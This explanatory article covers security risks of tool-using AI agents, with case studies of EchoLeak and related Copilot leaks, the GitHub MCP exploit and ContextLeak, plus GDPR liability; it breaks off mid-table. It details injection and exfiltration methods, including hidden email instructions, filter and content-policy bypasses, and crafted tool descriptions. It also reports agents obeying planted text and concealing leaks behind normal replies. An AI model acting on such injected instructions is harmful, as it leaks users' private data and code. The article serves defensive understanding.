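# Security risks of AI agents that use tools and run code: harm to reputation, privacy and intellectual property, and who is liable

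## How an agent uses tools, and how it can be turned to harm

An AI agent is a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, together with a program that runs it in a loop. The model produces only text, and the program carries out the actions that some of this text specifies, such as querying a database, sending an email, editing a file or running a command on a computer. Companies use agents to answer customers, write and test software, and browse the web on someone's behalf. Agents also create new security risks. An outsider who can get text into the model's input can sometimes steer what the program does, and the model can produce instructions that cause damage even when no outsider is involved.

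Engineers call the surrounding program scaffolding, or a harness. *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World* (Toner, Bansemer and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a usually simple interface between the model and the outside world. The paper treats being an agent as a matter of degree. A system is more of an agent the more complex its goals and surroundings are, the more it plans for itself and the more directly it acts. Direct action matters most for security, because an agent's mistake has usually happened by the time anyone notices, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does nothing until a person follows it. The agent that Toner and her co-organisers tried out at a workshop in 2024 reserved the wrong book at the wrong library branch. Today's agents are far more capable, but they still consist of a model and a harness.

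### The agent loop

Suppose an online furniture shop has an assistant that can read customer email, query the order database and send email. A customer writes to ask where her table is.

The assistant would follow the steps that *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. First, the program combines the shop's standing instructions, a description of each tool and its inputs, and the customer's email into one text, called the context. The context is everything the model is given when it chooses its next step. The program sends it to the model, which produces either a final message or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. Here the model requests a search for orders under the customer's address. It cannot run the search itself, so the program runs it, appends the result to the context and sends the whole text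 back to the model. The result includes the delivery date, and the model makes a second tool call to send a reply. The program sends the email and appends a confirmation. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call.

In Codex, each new prompt begins with the entire previous prompt, so anything that enters the context stays there and affects every later step, at least until the program condenses the history to save space. A single task can also involve hundreds of tool calls, too many for most people to check one by one.

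The shop can also use tools made by other people. It can add them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data sources. These tools' descriptions and results go into the same context as everything else the model reads.

### Orders and documents in one stream

The shop owner's instructions, the email and the database rows reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Programs label the parts of this sequence. Bolin lists four labels, from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user and assistant. (These labels describe kinds of message, not who is legally a developer or a user.) Companies train their models to give more weight to messages with higher-priority labels. But the model only learns a tendency to do so, and nothing in an ordinary model's machinery enforces the order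 of priority.

Older software had a similar problem, which programmers solved. Many websites build database commands in a language called SQL, and for years attackers typed fragments of SQL into web forms, which careless sites pasted into their own commands and ran. Programmers stopped this with parameterised queries, which send the database the command and the visitor's input separately, so the input is never treated as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns security staff not to expect the same solution for prompt injection. A language model doesn't receive data separately from instructions. It computes a likely next token from all the text so far, so an order in a customer's email can make the model likely to obey, just as an order from the shop's owner can. David C thinks it quite possible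 that nobody will ever fully fix this problem.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how well the labels work inside four openly available models. They built probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity at one token to estimate which label the model has, in effect, assigned to it. To stop the probes from picking up on style, they trained them on identical passages of web text wrapped in each label in turn. They then took users' messages from 200 real conversations and relabelled them as tool output, which is where a command on a hostile web page would appear. The probes still put the probability that the messages were user text at 76 to 88 percent. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack worked 2 percent of the time where the planted command registered least strongly as user text, and 70 percent of the time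 where it registered most strongly. So these models distinguish users' words from other text largely by how a passage sounds, which an attacker can control. The models tested had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and whether the largest commercial models work the same way inside is an open question.

The confusion also occurs when nobody is attacking. In *Can LLMs Separate Pasted Artifacts from User Speech?*, Panthi, Yeamin and Abdelfattah (2026) gave 20 models a simple editing job. Each prompt contained a request, a pasted text and, on the next line, a casual remark by the user that was not part of the text. Every model sometimes worked the remark into the edited version, at rates from 7.7 to 66.7 percent. The rate was 19 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 32 percent for GPT-5.6. A blank line before the remark did not help. Markers around the pasted text cut these two rates to 2 and 11.7 percent,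 and an added instruction to leave out anything beyond the markers cut both to zero. That is encouraging for editing, but the remarks were harmless and were not worded to get past the markers, whereas an attacker's text would be.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that a perfect separation is impossible in models of the usual design. Imagine the best possible detector, which looks at one of the model's internal representations and guesses whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If the two are equally common, the detector's error rate is

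½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two sets of representations differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap at all. The error is zero only when TV is exactly 1. At the model's input it cannot be 1, because the word "send" gets the same numerical representation whoever wrote it. Deeper in the model, where surrounding words have altered the representations, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it. Nor does the formula say how large the error must be. The result therefore rules out a guarantee, and it leaves room for models that very seldom fail.

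It also leaves out designs that enforce the separation from outside the model or build it into the model. In a defence called CaMeL, a program other than the model decides which tool calls to allow. *Origin Is All You Need* (2026) proposes a model that carries the origin of each token through all its layers.

### Four routes to a bad tool call

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its owner or user. The programmer Simon Willison, who did much to establish the term, distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which someone persuades a model to break its developer's rules, for instance to get a recipe for napalm. Prompt injection is a problem for anyone who connects a model to their own tools, but Willison (2025) complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that people who confuse the two dismiss it as an embarrassment for the company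 that made the model.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker gives instructions to the agent directly. If the furniture shop let visitors chat with its assistant, one could type instructions meant to override the owner's. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker needs no access to the agent and leaves instructions in something it will read while it works, such as an email, a web page or a bug report. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening system to approve it. The recruiter, who is the user here, has done nothing unusual and may never see the line.

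Tools themselves can be malicious. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) includes among its types of attacker one who tampers with plug-ins or with the files that describe tools. Because a tool's description enters the context, it can carry an injection. The tool can also do something not in its description, such as passing on a copy of whatever it receives. The model may behave correctly in that case, so training it would not help.

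An agent can also cause harm by mistake. An agent asked to clear out old test orders may guess wrongly which orders are tests and delete real ones. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit or that can be "accidentally triggered", which includes such errors. A filter that searches incoming mail for hostile instructions won't prevent these errors, because there are no hostile instructions to find. Restricting what the agent can delete limits the damage whatever the reason for the bad tool call.

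### The confused deputy

Security engineers were calling the underlying problem a "confused deputy" long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a nearly true story from about 1977, at a company that rented out time on its computers. A compiler, the program that turns a programmer's code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write to its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging notes, and one user named the billing file. He did not have permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission and allowed the write, so the billing records were lost.

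A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to state which master's authority it was using for which file. His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies a file and permits its holder to write to it. Under this scheme, the user would have had to give the compiler a ticket for the debugging file, and he had none for the billing records.

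The furniture shop's assistant is also a deputy, and it receives text from the owner, employees and anyone who knows the shop's email address. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Hardy's compiler wrote its statistics in one place in the code and its debugging notes in another, so a programmer could attach a different authority to each. In an agent, the different parties' instructions are mixed together in the context before the agent makes any request. David C advises developers to assume that the confusion will happen and to ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If the possible harm is intolerable, he says, the job may be a poor one for a language model.

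The harm an attacker could do through an agent depends on the agent's credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that let their holder act on a system. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder stated this principle in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, and justified it mainly as a way to limit the damage from "an accident or error". It applies both to an agent that goes wrong by itself and to one that a stranger has hijacked. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang similarly point out that text that is harmless to a chatbot with no tools can be dangerous to an agent with permission to write to a database.

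### One hostile email

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test for the worst combinations of capabilities. An agent is vulnerable to data theft if it can access private data, takes in content that an attacker could have written, and can send information out. The shop's assistant meets all three conditions.

A stranger sends the shop a message that begins with an ordinary complaint about a late delivery. Below the complaint, he adds a paragraph in white text on a white background. It is written as if it came from the shop's management, and it instructs the assistant to look up recent customers and include their details in its reply. An employee who opened the message would see only the complaint, but the program removes the colours and adds all the text to the context.

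The model must now continue a text that contains two sets of directions. It may well answer the complaint and ignore the rest; in tests by Ye and colleagues, most models resisted a plain command of this sort. But the outcome varies between runs, and the stranger can try again with different wording. If the model does follow the stranger's directions, it writes a tool call for the last two hundred orders. The program passes the call on because it is well formed. The database checks the assistant's credential, which covers every order because the owner never narrowed it, and returns names, addresses and phone numbers, which go into the context. The model then writes a second tool call to send the list to the stranger, and the mail server sends it because the assistant's account is allowed to send mail. Finally, the model reports that it has dealt with a complaint.

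Nobody stole a password, and every program worked as its makers intended. The log contains one search and one reply, the same two actions the agent took to answer the question about the table.

Letting the assistant write only to the person who wrote to it doesn't prevent this theft, because the thief is that person. Restricting the search does more. If the program, and not the model, fills in the sender's address, and the database returns only orders under that address, the stranger can extract at most his own order history. If he forges a customer's address, the restriction on outgoing mail helps, because the reply goes to the customer. David C recommends a general form of this idea, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Even then, the stranger might get the assistant to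 write something insulting under the shop's name, and publish it.

It is hard to be sure of blocking every way an agent can leak data. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an engineer's guide on Martin Fowler's software site, notes that an agent can leak data just by loading an image, because the image's web address can contain the data and the attacker's server records every address requested. The guide also describes a demonstration in which a company's issue tracker automatically imported support tickets from the public. A crafted ticket asked for access tokens to be posted as a comment on that ticket. The company might mistake the comment for internal housekeeping, but outsiders could read it.

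### What running code adds

The furniture shop's assistant has a short list of tools, and its owner could work out how each might be misused. Many agents, especially coding agents, have a tool that runs any command on a computer. In Codex, this tool takes a command, a folder to run it in and a time limit. An agent with such a tool can do whatever the machine and its credentials allow, so nobody can list all its possible actions. It can read every file in reach, install software, publish a program, or delete a database on another server if a key to that server is on the disk.

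Forbidding particular actions works badly under these conditions. *Agentic AI and Security* gives the example of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, which asks permission before it reads files outside its current project. Someone might trick it into writing and running a script that reads those files. The usual answer is a sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what any code running inside it can reach.

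A sandbox may give an agent's owner much less protection than the name suggests. It protects only what is outside it. If the folder inside holds a password and the agent can browse the web from there, all three parts of the trifecta are present inside the sandbox. Some tools also run outside the sandbox. Codex applies its sandbox to its own command tool, and Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers must provide their own safeguards.

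Researchers were slow to study the security of running code. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 3.5 percent dealt with it. About two thirds concerned inputs to the model, such as injections and jailbreaks, and papers on attacks outnumbered papers on defences by almost four to one.

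### Who gets hurt, and who answers for it

An agent can harm the reputation of the organisation that runs it if customers learn that the agent leaked their data, destroyed their records or insulted them. It can also harm the reputation of a named person by publishing something false or damaging about them. That person may have no connection with the organisation, and may have a defamation claim against it.

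Privacy, as Saltzer and Schroeder defined it, is the ability of a person or organisation to decide whether, when and to whom information about them is released. The two hundred customers on the stranger's list have lost that ability, even if he never uses the list. Data-protection law covers such losses when the information is about identifiable people.

Harm to intellectual property covers unwanted disclosure or copying of source code, designs, business secrets and similar material. The law generally protects a trade secret only as long as it stays secret, so an agent that posts one publicly may permanently end that protection. One leak can also cause several kinds of harm, as when a private code archive contains customers' records.

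The developer, the deployer and the user might each have to answer for the harm. The developer builds the model or the agent, the deployer puts it to work and grants its access, and the user gives it a task. In the furniture shop example, an AI company developed the model, and a software firm may have built the assistant around it. The shop is the deployer, and the employee who tells the assistant to clear the inbox is the user. One party can hold more than one role, as when a programmer runs a coding agent on her own laptop and is both deployer and user. The stranger who wrote in white letters holds none of these roles, and the victims may never find him.

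Toner and colleagues expect existing law to govern most disputes over agents, including the law of contract, agency (when one party acts for another) and tort (civil wrongs such as negligence), but they also expect disagreement over how it applies. Some legal claims depend on a wrongdoer's state of mind, and it is unclear what that means for a model. Negligence depends on what a careful organisation would have done, and the industry is still settling its standards. A customer whose address leaked would probably hold the shop responsible first, because it let the assistant read every order when it needed only one customer's. The shop might reply that the developer sold it a model that follows instructions from strangers, and the developer might reply that it disclosed this in its documentation.

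## EchoLeak: an email that could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research team of the company Aim Security, demonstrated an attack similar to the invented furniture shop theft on a widely used product, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers office workers' questions by searching the email, files and chat messages they have access to. Aim Labs found that a stranger could send an employee one email and later receive private data from that employee's Copilot session, even if the employee never opened the email or clicked on anything. Aim Labs named the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711.

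Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. According to a timeline that Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed from public records in *EchoLeak*, Microsoft made initial repairs by April, deployed the full fix in May and published an advisory on 11 June, the day Aim Labs released its findings. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, writes that as far as Aim Labs knows, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack before the fix.

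Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). The record at GCVE (2025) shows that both scores are for an easy attack over the network that needs no account and no action by the victim. Microsoft's score also counts damage beyond the component that has the flaw, and some ability to alter data. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, had recorded no exploitation as of 14 June 2025, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw had affected no customers.

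### From the inbox to the attacker's server

The attack begins with a text-only email, so a mail scanner has no attachment or malware to find. Anyone can send it from any address. It sits in the inbox until the employee next asks Copilot something.

Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches the organisation's material for passages related to the question and adds them to the context before the model answers. Such search systems commonly convert every passage and question into a list of numbers, and pick the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A short email would be close to only a few questions. Aim Labs therefore wrote a long one, which the system would cut into pieces, and presented each piece as a guide to a different office subject, such as onboarding or leave, with the same instructions in every piece. An employee who asked about parental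 leave could then bring those instructions into the context, alongside the company's own documents. Ravia says this worked for various topics but gives no success rate. Copilot had no barrier at this step between outside mail and internal files, which Reddy and Gujral class as a breach of least privilege.

Microsoft had a filter meant to catch prompt injections before they reached the model. Aim Labs got past it by wording the instructions as if they were for the employee, without mentioning Copilot or AI. Such wording is probably hard to filter reliably, since much ordinary office email asks the reader to do something. Ravia adds that developers need good collections of real injections to train such filters, and that these are scarce.

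In the instructions, the stranger asked for the most sensitive information in Copilot's context. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. It is another example of the confused deputy problem, because the stranger had no right to the files and Copilot did. The context held the conversation so far, any documents Copilot had just retrieved, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. The stranger therefore couldn't search the company's archive at will, and what he got depended on what the employee had been discussing with Copilot.

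The attacker still needed a way to get the data out of Copilot, which could not send email but could write links. A link's address can carry data to an attacker's server, just as an image's can. To prevent this, Microsoft used a second filter to remove links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. But the filter recognised only the most common way of writing a link in Markdown, the formatting notation that chatbots use. Markdown also lets a writer put the address on a separate line and refer to it by a label, and the filter did not remove links written that way.

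With a link, the employee would still have had to click. Aim Labs removed that step by having the model write an image instead, because a browser requests an image as soon as the answer appears. The same gap in the filter let the image through.

The remaining safeguard was the Content Security Policy of Copilot's web page, a list of the addresses from which the browser may load images. The list included many of Microsoft's own services but not the attacker's server. Aim Labs found a SharePoint address that would fetch content from any other address given to it, but the employee would first have had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. Aim Labs then found a preview service in Microsoft Teams that did the same without an invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams passed the request on to the attacker's server with the private data in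 the address.

The email also included a request that its "recipient" not mention it, for compliance reasons, so Copilot did not list the email among its sources. Reddy and Gujral say the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

Such an attack is usually called "zero-click", although nothing happens until the victim uses Copilot. But companies pay for Copilot so that their employees will use it, and being careful with suspicious email would not have prevented the attack.

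Reddy and Gujral mainly recommend that Copilot not use outside email to answer questions about internal matters unless the user asks for it. This would have stopped the attack near its start, whatever wording the attacker chose. It would also make Copilot less useful, since the answer to a question about a project often depends on what a client wrote last week. They also suggest marking outside text with tags and telling the model not to follow any instructions inside them. They worked only from published material and did not test either idea.

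### The exits Microsoft closed, and new ones

Theft through links was known before 2025. On the day EchoLeak was disclosed, Willison (2025) said that a dozen products had already had the same basic problem, which he attributed to what he calls the "lethal trifecta". Microsoft's fix closed the route that Aim Labs had found, but researchers have since found several others.

In January 2026 the data-security company Varonis published an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version. It starts with a link to Microsoft's real Copilot site. The link's address contains a prompt, which the site runs as though the user had typed it. Varonis' *Reprompt* explains that Copilot removed private data from web addresses before opening them, but only on the first request. The researchers therefore asked Copilot to do everything twice. In their test it removed a secret phrase from the address on the first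 attempt but sent it on the second. The attacker's server could then reply with further instructions, each based on the data it had just received, so the original link did not show what the attacker would take. The theft continued even if the user closed the tab. Microsoft has patched the flaw, which did not affect its business customers.

SearchLeak, which Varonis published that June, did affect them. It used the same kind of link against the search page of the business version. Microsoft had protected that page by converting any web code in Copilot's answer into harmless text, but only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so by then it had already requested the attacker's image. The Content Security Policy failed much as it had in EchoLeak. It allowed Bing, whose image search fetches a picture from any address a visitor supplies. Varonis' *SearchLeak*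 (2026) shows the attacker's server receiving the title of an email that contained a login code. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that Microsoft rated this flaw critical too.

According to Varonis' *CoSnitch*, Varonis reported a third one-click flaw in December 2025, but Microsoft didn't ship patches until 18 August 2026, about eight months later.

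The zero-click attack has also returned. On 3 December 2026, Simonovich (2026) announced in *ReLeak* that Aim Labs, now part of Cato Networks, had found three new ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot with an email. The data left through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran.

AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) dates Microsoft's patches to 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and reports that a documented block on outgoing traffic from Copilot's sandbox failed.

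All these reports come from companies that sell protection against such attacks, and all describe demonstrations, with no known theft, so they are weak evidence of how often criminals do this. They are much better evidence that blocking routes for leaking data one at a time doesn't end the problem, since researchers kept finding new ones in the same product for a year and a half after the EchoLeak fix.

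### Measuring leaks the user cannot see

The Copilot reports show that a leak is possible, but not how often an attempt succeeds. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Silent Egress* for an agent they built. It used the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a small open model far weaker than today's leading ones. The agent had a tool for making web requests, and its context already contained a secret key. The user always asked for a summary of a web page, and the program fetched the page and added its text to the context. Instructions on the page disguised the theft as a routine connection check that had to include the key.

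The researchers put the instructions in the page's title, description, body or link text, had the agent reach the page directly or through a chain of redirects, and asked for the key either in one piece or in four pieces, each in a separate request. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. Data reached the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88 percent, and in none of 120 further runs with harmless pages. In 95 percent of the successful attacks, the agent's reply to the user looked normal, so a safety check limited to the replies would have missed them.

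Splitting the key made the attack less reliable. Some data leaked in 238 of 240 runs when the instructions asked for the whole key, and in 185 of 240 when they asked for pieces. But splitting helps the attacker because a filter that searches for keys would not recognize a four-character fragment. Lan and colleagues also report how often sensitive data appeared in the first request and in the first three, but those numbers are best left aside because the second figure is lower than the first for split keys, which is impossible under their own definition.

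They then tried defences against the simplest attack, with 30 runs for each.

| Defence | Runs in which data got out |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| A warning in the standing instructions not to obey web content | 20 |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 30 |
| Warning and tags together | 17 |
| A list of permitted addresses, enforced by the program | 0 |

The tags that Reddy and Gujral recommend made no difference here, though they might work better with a stronger model. The list of permitted addresses worked because it did not depend on the model's behaviour. The agent still attempted the theft in all 30 runs, and the program blocked the request each time.

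Other filters also stopped every leak, but the evidence for them is weaker. One blocked addresses containing words such as "collect", the word in the attacker's test address. Another blocked random-looking strings, and the agent made no attempts to leak data while it was on. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided such strings because of the monitoring, but they don't describe how the model could have known about it.

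The researchers acknowledge that their setup favoured the attacker, because the secret was in plain view and there were few standing instructions. They argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. That is possible, but the experiment did not test any stronger models, and companies also train those models to resist injections. The perfect score for the list of permitted addresses also calls for caution, because the attacker's server was plainly outside the list. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both got past such a list through a permitted address that would forward a request anywhere, so one careless service on the list can make it ineffective.

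### When a leak is a personal data breach

If a real attacker had used EchoLeak in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would apply if the stolen text included personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. Article 4 defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. An open vulnerability is not a personal data breach until it leads to one of those results. The theft of a product design that contains no personal data is not one either, although other law may protect the design. The definition also covers accidents, such as an agent sending a personnel file to the wrong person with no attacker involved.

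The GDPR divides duties between controllers, which decide why and how to process personal data, and processors, which handle the data on a controller's behalf. A company that gives its staff Copilot is normally the controller for the email and files Copilot searches, and Microsoft's standard terms for business customers make Microsoft the processor. More generally, an agent's deployer is usually the controller and the supplier is the processor, but a supplier that used the data for its own purposes would become a controller for that use.

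Article 32 requires both to keep the data secure to a degree that suits the risk. The controller must also choose processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and Article 28 requires a contract in which the processor agrees, among other things, to help with security and breach notification. This arrangement fits EchoLeak a little awkwardly, because the employer carries the main duties but could not inspect or repair Microsoft's filters. It could decide whether to use Copilot and which files to let Copilot search.

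Under Article 33, a processor that becomes aware of a breach must notify the controller "without undue delay", but the article sets no fixed number of hours. The controller must notify the data-protection regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. It can send the details in stages, and it must keep a record of every breach, even those it doesn't have to report. If the risk to people is high, Article 34 also requires the controller to tell them without undue delay.

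The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, considers a controller "aware" of a breach once the controller is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. If the processor finds the breach, the controller's 72 hours start when the processor informs it.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to relax these rules in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Controllers would have 96 hours to notify regulators, would have to report only breaches likely to cause a high risk, and would file through a single EU entry point. The current 72-hour deadline and lower risk threshold apply until the European Parliament and the Council adopt the amendments and they take effect.

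### Compensation and fines

Anyone who suffers damage from an infringement of the GDPR, including distress, can claim compensation under Article 82. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that the claimant must show damage as well as an infringement, but that the damage need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. Later that year, in a case about data hackers had stolen from Bulgaria's tax agency, it held that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. It also held that a successful hack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller has to prove its security was appropriate.

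An employer whose data leaked through EchoLeak could meet part of that burden by pointing to Aim Labs' finding that no setting would have helped. A claimant might answer that the employer had let Copilot search salary files that hardly anyone needed to ask about. A processor is liable only if it broke the duties the GDPR places on processors or went against the controller's lawful instructions, so a claim against Microsoft would probably depend on whether it had breached Article 32. The claimant would stress that the link filter missed a standard form of link, while Microsoft would stress that it had several layers of defence and that the combination of methods was new. No court has decided such a case, and both arguments seem reasonable. If both companies were responsible for the same damage, the claimant could recover full compensation from either one, which could then seek a share from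 the other.

Regulators can also fine companies. The maximum fine for failures of security or notification is €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. This rises to €20 million or 4 percent for breaking the GDPR's basic principles, which include keeping personal data secure. A leak doesn't automatically lead to a fine. Regulators consider factors such as how serious the infringement was, whether the company was negligent and what it did to limit the damage.

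### Who would have had to notify whom

Suppose the victim is a payroll company in Dublin and today's rules apply. An employee asks Copilot about sick leave. Copilot retrieves the attacker's email along with some real files, and the text of those files leaks through Teams without the employee noticing.

Weeks later, at nine on a Monday morning, Microsoft's engineers find the requests in their logs and establish that they contained this customer's data. Microsoft must tell the payroll company without undue delay, and does so at nine on Tuesday. The payroll company has until about nine on Friday to notify Ireland's Data Protection Commission. It probably won't know exactly what was in every request by then, so it reports what it knows and sends the rest later.

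The payroll company's other duties depend on what the files contained. If they included its own employees' medical notes, the risk to those employees is high, and the company must tell them without undue delay. If they contained only a list of meeting-room bookings, it might reasonably judge the risk negligible and just record the breach. If they held the salaries and bank details of its clients' employees, the company is a processor for that data and must alert each client without undue delay. Each client, as controller, then has its own 72 hours to notify its regulator and probably has to warn its staff.

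The weeks before Microsoft looked at its logs do not count towards the 72 hours. This weakens the rule against attacks like this one, which leave the victim no visible sign. But a company that had no way to detect the leak would gain little from not knowing about it, because the regulator could treat the lack of monitoring as a security failure.

The United States has no general federal equivalent. Every state has its own breach-notification law, and most cover a much narrower range of information, typically a name and something like a Social Security number, driver's licence number or bank login. An email about an employee's divorce, for example, would be personal data under the GDPR, but most state laws would not require notice if it were stolen.

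If the payroll files contained California residents' Social Security numbers, California law would require the business that owns the data to notify those residents within 30 days of discovering the breach. If it had to notify more than 500 of them, it would have to send the state's attorney general a copy of the notice within 15 days of notifying them. A supplier that merely holds the data must alert the owner immediately after discovering the breach, much as a processor must in Europe. New York also allows 30 days for notifying residents. Separate federal rules cover some organisations. Hospitals, for example, have up to 60 days to tell patients, and companies listed on US stock exchanges must disclose a cybersecurity incident to investors within four business days of deciding that it is material.

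## The GitHub connector: private code that could be copied into public view

GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code. Each project has a repository, which its owner can make public or private. Anyone with an account can post an issue, usually a bug report, on a public repository, and anyone can read its pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. In *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the security company Invariant Labs describes using one issue on a public repository to make an agent read the owner's private repositories and publish what it found in a public pull request. Companies keep unreleased products and valuable code in private repositories, so this kind of leak mainly threatens intellectual property.

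### How MCP gave the agent its tools

The agent was Claude Desktop, Anthropic's application for personal computers, which connected to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic introduced this standard in 2024, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026).

MCP divides the work between a client, which is part of the program that runs the agent, and servers, which offer tools. The client requests a list of tools from each server and adds each tool's name, plain-language description and required inputs to the model's context. When the model calls a tool, the client passes the call to the right server, which carries it out. GitHub's server includes tools for reading issues, reading files and opening pull requests. It acts through the user's account, as heise's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains, so it can also reach the user's private repositories.

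Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the official specification, recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that, to prevent leaks, programs show the user a call's inputs before sending them. A program can comply with the standard without following either recommendation.

### A leak made of permitted steps

Invariant Labs set up an account with several private repositories and a public one for a simple Pac-Man game. They posted an issue on the public repository, as any stranger could have. In it, they complained that the game's author was too little known and asked for a description of him, based on all his repositories, to be added to the project.

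The user asked the agent, which ran on the then very new Claude 4 Opus, to look at the game's open issues. The agent read the planted issue, opened the private repositories and created a pull request in the game's repository. The pull request named the private projects and included the user's salary and his plan to move to South America. According to Willison in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, the planted instructions covered only README files, the introductory notes that come with a project. The tool that reads a README can also read source code. Invariant Labs does not report how often the attack succeeded.

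Every tool worked as intended. The issue was public, and the user's account could read the private files and open a pull request on its own repository. GitHub checked whether the account could take each action, but it could not check where the text of the pull request came from, because the model had written it. The current version of MCP doesn't help because it has no sessions, so a server cannot rely on the protocol to link one call to the next. Invariant Labs therefore concluded that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing its server.

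By default, Claude Desktop asked the user to approve each tool call, so a careful user might have wondered why a question about a Pac-Man game required access to a private repository. But Invariant Labs observes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking the calls.

Invariant Labs recommend limiting an agent to one repository per session, with a program outside the model enforcing the limit. This would have stopped the leak whatever the issue contained. It would also stop an agent from updating an application and the library it depends on in the same session, if they are in separate repositories. Invariant Labs sell software that enforces such rules, but an owner can get much of the benefit by giving the agent a token that works for only one repository. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now looks after MCP, advises giving a server's token only the permissions it needs, and using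 separate paths for reading and writing.

GitHub added a partial defence in August 2025. Its server now scans tool calls involving public repositories for passwords and keys. GitHub (2025) presents this as protection against prompt injection. Passwords and keys often have a recognisable format, but salaries and pricing algorithms don't, so the scan would probably have missed everything in Invariant Labs' pull request.

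In March 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) described other proposals, which would label tools that return sensitive data and tools that can send data out, so that a client could notice when an agent was about to use one after the other. But whoever runs the server would supply the labels, and the specification already forbids clients to trust such labels unless they trust the server.

### Tools designed to collect the context

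None of the tools in Invariant Labs' demonstration were malicious. An attacker who controls a tool doesn't need to plant an issue, because the tool's name and description are already in the model's context. But a tool normally receives only the inputs the model gives it. A weather tool, for example, receives the name of a city but not the rest of the conversation.

Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ContextLeak*, looked for descriptions that would overcome this. Their attack requires the agent to choose the malicious tool and copy its own context into the tool's inputs. The tool then sends those inputs to the attacker, which is easy if the attacker runs the MCP server, because the tool call itself delivers the data.

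The researchers had a small model, Qwen3-8B, write names and descriptions, and improved it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce more of whatever scores well. They tested each description on an agent working for one of 800 simulated users. Each user had a request, three rounds of earlier conversation and three to five honest tools. When the target was the request or the conversation, the score was

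0 if the agent did not choose the tool, and 1 + ½ (S + L) if it did.

S measures how closely the tool's inputs matched the real context, word for word. It equals 1 − d/n, where d is the number of words one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, and n is the length of the longer text. L is 1 if the two texts are equally long and falls towards 0 as their lengths diverge. A perfect copy therefore scores 2, while a tool that the agent chose but gave almost no context scores only slightly above 1. The model wrote 512 descriptions in each of 300 rounds, guided by summaries of what had worked and failed earlier.

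The descriptions it learned to write present the tool as a normal first step for any task, and complete information as a technical requirement for a correct result. They contain no instruction to reveal anything. Jia and colleagues tried them on 200 new simulated users.

| Information the attacker wanted | Qwen3-8B chose the tool | GPT-5.1 chose the tool |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 92% | 71% |
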